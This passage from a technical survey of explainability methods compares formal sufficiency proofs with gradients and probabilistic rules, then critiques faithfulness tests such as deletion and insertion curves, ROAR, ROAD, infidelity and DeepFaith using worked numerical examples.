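This makes the published comparison misleading. ViTaX took 11.9 seconds per MNIST digit and reported 121 pixels, which Wang and colleagues count as better than VeriX's 472 because the set is smaller. But ViTaX's set contains the pixels that the proof allows to change. The other 663 must stay fixed, which is more than VeriX fixes, and the proof rules out only one of the nine other digits. Counting smaller sets as better would also favor less precise verifiers. On a smaller network, an exact verifier proved that 130 pixels could change, while an approximate one could prove this for only 111. The approximate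 verifier's advantage is that it was 15 times faster.

ViTaX also handled networks with up to 694,000 parameters in less than 70 seconds per image. For these larger networks, it used a verification method called CP-Star. The source cited for CP-Star describes a probabilistic analysis, so these results likely hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

### Comparison with the gradient

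A proof over a region holds exactly throughout that region, whereas a gradient score is faithful only in some neighbourhood of unknown size. (A curvature bound also gives a guarantee over a region, but for the slope instead of the class.) However, the proof does not give the direction or size of a feature's effect. For g = 3x₁ − x₂, as for f, the set {x₁} is sufficient at (0.8, 0.5), and x₁ > 1/3 guarantees the positive class. But raising x₂ lowers g and raises f, as their gradients show: (3, −1) for g and (3, 1) for f.

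Conversely, the gradient does not determine which sets are sufficient. The logit 3x₁ + x₂ − 2.6 has the same gradient as f and is also positive at (0.8, 0.5), but fixing x₁ is not sufficient there, because the logit falls to −0.2 when x₂ = 0. The two kinds of explanation provide different information. For a rejected loan applicant, a sufficient set identifies changes that cannot help, but recourse requires a change that does. The verifier's counterexamples are closer to recourse, though they may involve changes that are large or that the applicant could not make.

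The proofs also take much longer to compute. Computing a gradient takes little longer than running the model, but VeriX took over ten minutes to explain one image of a digit. A bank could probably still use the proofs for a small model with a few dozen features, especially if it only needed them for disputed decisions.

### Rules that hold with high probability

Allowing exceptions can give smaller sets in less time. Fixing the features in a probabilistic sufficient set keeps the class the same with at least a chosen probability when the other features vary at random. Wang and colleagues adapted LIME and Anchors, a later method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, to look for such sets. On MNIST, the adapted methods fixed 44 and 42 pixels on average and took 3 to 4 seconds. VeriX fixed far more pixels and took far longer.

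The result depends on the distribution of the other features and on the required probability. If the inputs to f are uniform over the square, the class is positive with probability 0.83 when no feature is fixed. If the required probability is 0.8, the empty set is therefore enough, and the explanation shows only that the positive class is common. Fixing x₂ at 0.5 leaves the probability at 0.83, and fixing x₁ at 0.8 raises it to 1.

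Anchors normally gives rules with ranges instead of fixed values. A rule's coverage is the probability that a random input satisfies it, and its precision is the probability that such an input has the same class as the original. For f, the rule x₁ > 1/3 has a coverage of 0.67 and a precision of 1. The rule x₁ > 0.2 covers more inputs but allows a few exceptions, with a coverage of 0.8 and a precision of 0.97.

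But those exceptions affect what a reader can infer. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that rules with a precision of 1 are informative for decision trees of any depth, while rules with a lower precision are informative only if the depth is limited. A rule with a precision of 1 can exclude some lists of outputs on randomly drawn inputs because it fixes the class of every input in its region.

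Suppose instead that a rule has a precision of 0.99 and the reader draws 1,000 inputs that satisfy it. A deep enough tree could put each input in its own region and give all 1,000 the other class. These regions can be as small as we like, so the rule can still have a precision of 0.99 for that tree. The rule is therefore compatible with any assignment of classes to the 1,000 inputs. It is still useful to someone who accepts a probabilistic guarantee, because the next random input that satisfies it has the stated class with probability 0.99.

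The same argument strengthens the objection to sufficient sets with zero volume. If a set fixes a continuous feature at 0.8, a deep tree can satisfy the guarantee with a very thin slice around 0.8 that contains none of the sampled inputs. The reader then learns nothing certain about the sample, even though the guarantee holds perfectly. Interval explanations and space explanations avoid this problem if their regions have positive probability. Unlike gradients, they need no assumption about how fast the model changes.

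Only a proof can show that a rule has no exceptions, because sampling can miss them. Even if 1,000 random inputs all have the expected class, the rate of exceptions could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

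## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Verifiers cannot yet handle most large networks, so researchers usually test an explanation by changing some features, running the model again and checking whether the output changes as expected from the explanation's scores. Researchers cannot delete continuous features the way they delete words, so the result can depend on the replacement values they choose.

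### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed two tests of image explanations that need no human judges. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features by score, highest first.
2. Set the top feature to a replacement value, such as black for a pixel, and record the probability of the class that the model originally predicted.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none of the original values remain.
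4. Plot the probability against the number of replaced features and measure the area under the curve.

A small area counts as good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts with every feature at its replacement value and restores the original values from the top of the ranking, so a large area counts as good.

Suppose a classifier's logit is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, the input is (4, 2, 1, 0) and the average input is (4, 1, −1, −3). Gradient × input gives the scores 4, 2, 1 and 0. SHAP, which measures each feature against its average, gives 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both sets of scores are exact, but they rank the features in opposite orders. The logit starts at 7, and the last column is the average of the logit's values after each deletion.

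| Replacement | Method | Logit after 1, 2, 3 and 4 deletions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Gradient × input | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Zero | SHAP | 7, 6, 4, 0 | 4.25 |
| Mean | Gradient × input | 7, 6, 4, 1 | 4.50 |
| Mean | SHAP | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2.00 |

Gradient × input does better than SHAP when the replacement is zero, and SHAP does better when it is the mean. Converting the logits to probabilities would not change either result, because the better method's logit is never above the other's at any step. The gradient gives all four features a score of 1, which is exactly right by Definition 4, but its result in this test could be the best or the worst in the table, depending on how the software breaks ties.

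The example also shows that the test cannot tell whether the model uses a feature that already equals its replacement value. The first feature is already at its mean of 4, so replacing it with the mean changes nothing. The same is true of the fourth feature when the replacement is zero. Similarly, if a patient has average blood pressure, replacing it with the average cannot show whether the model uses blood pressure.

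Deletion and insertion can also disagree with each other. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show that the two areas are equivalent if both tests use the same replacement. But their formula for deletion keeps the highest-ranked features, so it describes removal from the bottom of the ranking. The usual version, which removes from the top, is equivalent to insertion for a linear output but not in general. Take the function

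f(x) = 3(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) + x₃

at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the replacement. Either of the first two features is enough to supply the 3. The best order for deletion is x₁, x₂, x₃, because the output falls far only when both of the first two are gone. The best order for insertion is x₁, x₃, x₂, because x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is back.

On images, the two tests also run the model on different inputs, since deletion starts from the real photograph and insertion from an artificial image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for this reason. It also found that sharply focused maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion.

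Researchers still use the deletion and insertion tests but have not agreed on what should replace the removed features. Møller and colleagues follow *RISE* in using black for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, and report the difference between the areas under the two curves. Kavak and Wachinger use the average colour of the dataset for both tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean and blurred replacements. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one replacement, but it still depends on which replacements are included. For a linear output, for example, averaging the curves for zero and the mean gives the same curve as replacing each feature with the value halfway between them.

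The choice of replacement may matter less in practice than in the four-feature example. Møller and colleagues compared three methods on one image network, using noise, black and blur as replacements. Changing the replacement changed the scores considerably but not the order of the methods. Their own method, Ra-NEM, scored best each time. It is a network they had trained to do well on these curves with all three kinds of replacement. Averaged over four image networks, Ra-NEM scored 0.494 and the plain gradient scored 0.294, the lowest of nine methods. The low score is weak evidence against the gradient, because the gradient describes small changes to the input and the test makes large ones.

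### Retraining after removal

A network's output may change because the altered image is unfamiliar, not because the missing pixels were important, as the blacked-out photographs described earlier showed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent on the original images to 0.5 per cent on the altered ones. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the drop had come from the images being unfamiliar.

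The ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) test removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. Explanations that cause a larger drop are rated as better. The experiments covered 18 methods on three image datasets, with five networks trained for every method and level of removal. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did no better than random scores, and SmoothGrad did worse than the single explanations it averages. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

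Besides the computation it requires, the main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model rather than the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that if accuracy drops, the original network very probably used the missing pixels too. It is less safe to conclude from unchanged accuracy that the original network did not use them. In the earlier example of income recorded twice, an explanation may correctly identify the copy the model uses, but removing that copy does not lower accuracy because the retrained model uses the other one. Hooker and colleagues suggested removing features at several levels and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy once every copy is gone.

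### Less conspicuous replacements

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network can learn from the pattern of missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object and ROAR removes it, but the retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good explanation a bad score. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network on only the patterns of missing pixels. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with the patterns from one method, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on full images.

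ROAD (RemOve And Debias) makes the removed pixels hard to see. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, and then adds a little noise. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves for all of them at once. With this replacement, eight explanation methods ranked similarly whether the most important or the least important pixels were removed first. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.61, compared with −0.01 for a fixed colour. Retraining the classifier also made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD skips it. Without retraining, testing one method took 33 seconds, whereas ROAR took more than an hour.

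Tabular data has no neighbouring pixels to average. One could replace a patient's blood pressure with a prediction from the other columns, but the test would then partly measure how well those columns predict it, as conditional SHAP does. Even in images, averaging can still miss pixels that the network relies on. A pixel in a clear blue sky is already close to the average of its neighbours, so replacing it changes almost nothing, even if the network relies on the sky.

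More recent evidence suggests that explanations can do better on ROAR and ROAD without being more faithful to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred explanations before testing them. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, though some of the improvements were small.

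The likely reason is that removing a solid block destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. In their ROAR test on photographs of birds, networks retrained without a random half of the pixels reached 71.0 per cent accuracy, but only 28.2 per cent when the missing half was a single random rectangle.

Song and colleagues also prove that an explanation can improve its ROAR result while losing all its information about the model. In their example, the data has two random binary features, and the class always equals the first. A rule that always names the first feature gets a perfect result without using the model. If the model uses the second feature, an explanation that correctly names it gets the worst possible result. ROAR measures how much information about the class is left in the data, so it reflects what the model uses only if the model has found the best features.

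Both tests are still used despite these criticisms. *H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD because deletion and insertion create artefacts and ROAR requires compute-intensive retraining. ROAD reduces both problems, but the blurring result means a good ROAD score may partly reflect the shape of the map.

### Training the model to accept gaps

Madsen and colleagues fine-tune a language model on masked texts so that masked inputs will be familiar to it during the test. They leave half of each batch intact and mask a randomly chosen share of the words, from none to all, in each text of the other half. They then compare the model's internal activations on the test inputs with those on validation texts masked in the same way. A significant difference shows that the test inputs are unfamiliar, but the absence of one does not prove that they are familiar. During the test, they recalculate the words' importance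 scores after each round of masking, so that a word can move up the ranking once its duplicate is masked.

This approach tests the same model that is intended for use, which removes the main objection to ROAR. However, it requires someone to fine-tune the model before deployment. An auditor who fine-tuned a lender's finished model would be testing a different model from the one the lender uses.

A classifier for medical records could be trained in the same way if each feature had an extra input to mark it as missing. The test could then mark a patient's blood pressure as missing instead of substituting another value. But the output for a patient with missing values would depend on how the model learned to handle them during training.

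### Infidelity

Deletion curves use only the order of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also uses their sizes. Let I be a random change, so that the model runs on x − I instead of x. The scores s predict that the output will fall by I·s. The infidelity of s is the average squared error of this prediction:

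E[(I·s − (C(x) − C(x − I)))²].

To find the scores with the lowest infidelity, set the derivative with respect to s to zero:

E[IIᵀ] s = E[I (C(x) − C(x − I))],

where IIᵀ is the matrix of products IᵢIⱼ. If E[IIᵀ] has an inverse, multiplying both sides by it gives the only solution. This is ordinary least squares, with the fitted function forced to be exact at x.

The solution depends on the distribution of I. Suppose first that I has a fixed length r and is equally likely to point in any direction. With k features, E[IIᵀ] is r²/k times the identity matrix. Because C is differentiable, the fall in output is I·g plus an error e(I) that shrinks faster than r, where g is the gradient. The best scores are therefore

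s = g + (k/r²) E[I e(I)].

The last term is at most k/r times the largest error, so as r approaches 0, the term vanishes and the best scores approach the gradient. Yeh and colleagues prove a similar result for small changes to one feature at a time.

Now suppose that I is always the full step from the reference x′ to the input, x − x′. The average contains only one squared error, and it is zero whenever

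(x − x′)·s = C(x) − C(x′).

This is completeness, with each feature's contribution written as its change times its score. For the logit of our heart-disease patient, whose blood pressure is 20 mmHg and glucose 1 mmol/L above the reference patient's, completeness requires 20s₁ + s₂ = 1.6. The model's weights, 0.05 and 0.6, satisfy this. So do 0.08 and 0, which attribute the whole change to blood pressure, and 1 and −18.4, which make glucose look strongly protective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also notes that complete methods trivially pass a test of completeness.

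Other choices of I lead to other familiar methods. Every row of this table comes from Yeh and colleagues except the second, which follows from Stein's lemma, used earlier to show that the slope of LIME's fitted line is the averaged gradient.

| Changes to the input | Scores with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Vanishingly small, in all directions equally | Gradient |
| Gaussian noise of a fixed size | SmoothGrad |
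| One feature at a time set to its reference | Occlusion |
| Random sets of features set to the reference, with Shapley's weights | Shapley values |
| All features set to the reference | Any complete scores |

(In the last three rows, multiplying each score by the feature's change gives its contribution. The Shapley row also requires an exact prediction when all the features change together. Without this condition, a model with two features gives occlusion instead.)

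Infidelity therefore cannot establish whether the gradient is more faithful than the Shapley value, because the choice of input changes determines which one scores better. It can measure how badly a method predicts the effects of the changes that someone cares about. If a doctor wants to know the effect of changes of up to 10 mmHg, infidelity over those changes is a sensible test.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons in a credit-denial notice by their baseline Shapley contributions, measured against an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues construct a faithfulness measure that always gives these reasons the top score. The measure replaces random groups of factors with the approved applicant's values and correlates the fall in the log-odds of default with the share of the named reasons that the group contains. The bank could truthfully report a perfect result,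 so a regulator would need to ask whether this measure suits the purpose of the notice.

### One explanation for ten metrics

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding et al., 2025) claims that a single explanation can be optimal on ten common metrics at once, including deletion, insertion and infidelity. If so, the choice of metric would not matter much.

Guo and colleagues consider scores that, for every possible collection of feature sets, achieve the highest possible correlation between a set's total score and the change in output when that set is removed. They prove that such scores would also give the best ranking for deletion, insertion and four related metrics, but they assume without proof that such scores exist.

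For many models, no scores are best on every test. The function 3(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) + x₃ is again an example, at (1, 1, 1) with zero as the replacement. When a test compares only two sets of inputs, the correlation is highest if the set with the higher total score is the one whose removal lowers the output more. Removing x₂ alone changes nothing and removing x₃ alone lowers the output by 1, so x₃ needs a higher score than x₂. But removing x₁ and x₂ lowers the output by 3, while removing x₁ and x₃ lowers it by 1, so x₂ needs a higher score than x₃. No scores satisfy both conditions. Deletion and insertion also have no common optimum for this function, because their best rankings differ.

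The condition holds when the effects of removing features add up, as in a linear model whose features all raise the output. Even then, the claim is narrower than the metrics' names suggest. Guo and colleagues replace the squared error in infidelity with a correlation, so doubling every score no longer changes the result. They also restrict scores to between 0 and 1, so a score can't show that a feature lowers the output. Their proof for insertion requires the same replacement value as for deletion, whereas many evaluations use a different value for each.

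The researchers trained a network to produce explanations and compared it with existing methods on 12 tasks. It had the best average rank across the ten metrics on every task, though it tied for best on two. Its average ranks ranged from 1.8 to 4.4, whereas an explanation that was optimal on all ten metrics would average 1. They had also trained the network on existing explanations that they selected with the same ten metrics. When they trained it only to maximise the correlation in their theorem, it failed to converge. The results show that a network can learn to do fairly well on many metrics together, which is useful but much weaker than the theorem.

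### Softer tests for text

Removal tests for language models have moved towards continuous inputs. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) introduced soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency because the originals treat every word in a rationale the same, no matter how much the words' scores differ.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes a version for models that generate text. For soft sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding, the vector that represents it, with probability 0.8. Otherwise the test sets the vector to zero. For soft comprehensiveness, the word keeps its embedding with probability 0.2. The test then measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word change, relative to the change when every embedding is zero.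 This avoids cutting words out of the text, but the test still needs a replacement value, and using zero may give the model unfamiliar inputs because no word has a zero embedding.

Huang and Chan found that these measures are biased toward methods that give high scores to everything, because keeping more of the text keeps the output closer to the original. On film reviews, with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132. Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.089, so it appeared less faithful than random scores.

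Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, which they choose so that the scores average a target π. Suppose that one method scores two words 0.5 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.25 and 0.04. The first method keeps 35 per cent of the words on average and the second 14.5 per cent. If the target is 0.35, the correction takes the square root of the second method's scores, and the two become identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. (A word with a score of exactly zero stays at zero under any positive power, so a method that gives most words zero cannot reach the higher targets.)

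After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models tested, but they still beat at least two of the eight methods on comprehensiveness on each model. Huang and Chan's method had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but no method was clearly best on sufficiency. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan leave open whether this is because the model needs more context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

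### Tests with a known answer

These tests all substitute for a list of correct scores, which nobody has for a real network. Researchers can get such a list by building the model or the data themselves. The 2022 comparison with logistic regression weights did this. Madsen and colleagues also describe using fully synthetic tasks, or planting a misleading cue in real texts to see whether explanations reveal it.

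Comparing scores with a known answer is a good way to find mistakes in a calculation. For example, checking the SHAP scores of one simple linear model against the exact formula would probably have revealed the apparent mix-up of classes in the 2022 comparison. But this method cannot determine whether scores should be weights or contributions, because someone has to decide that before writing the answers.

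The answer must also describe the model, not just the data. Suppose the first feature is a signal plus interference, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the interference alone, x₂ = η. The class depends only on z, so x₂ alone provides no information about the class. But the model x₁ − x₂ uses x₂ to remove the interference and recover z exactly. The gradient's score of −1 for x₂ is therefore correct, although a test that listed only x₁ as important would mark it as an error.

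Hooker and colleagues' check of ROAR has this problem. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the class, and fitted a linear model by least squares. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a failure of the test. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features. But all 16 features shared a source of interference, and a least-squares model generally uses the uninformative ones to subtract it. Removing them lowered the original model's accuracy because the model was using them, so the test without retraining was closer to the truth about the model, although retraining correctly showed which features carried information about the class.

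Passing a test with a known answer on one model is also limited evidence that a method is faithful on others. Madsen and colleagues report that the researchers who planted cues in real texts concluded that a method's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. A method that finds a planted cue in one classifier may therefore miss a subtler one in another.

The gradient score can be tested against a known answer computed from the differentiable classifier itself. Anyone with access to the model can check whether the score's error shrinks as Definition 4 requires. This check needs no replacement value, retrained network or synthetic dataset, but it does not test larger changes to the input.
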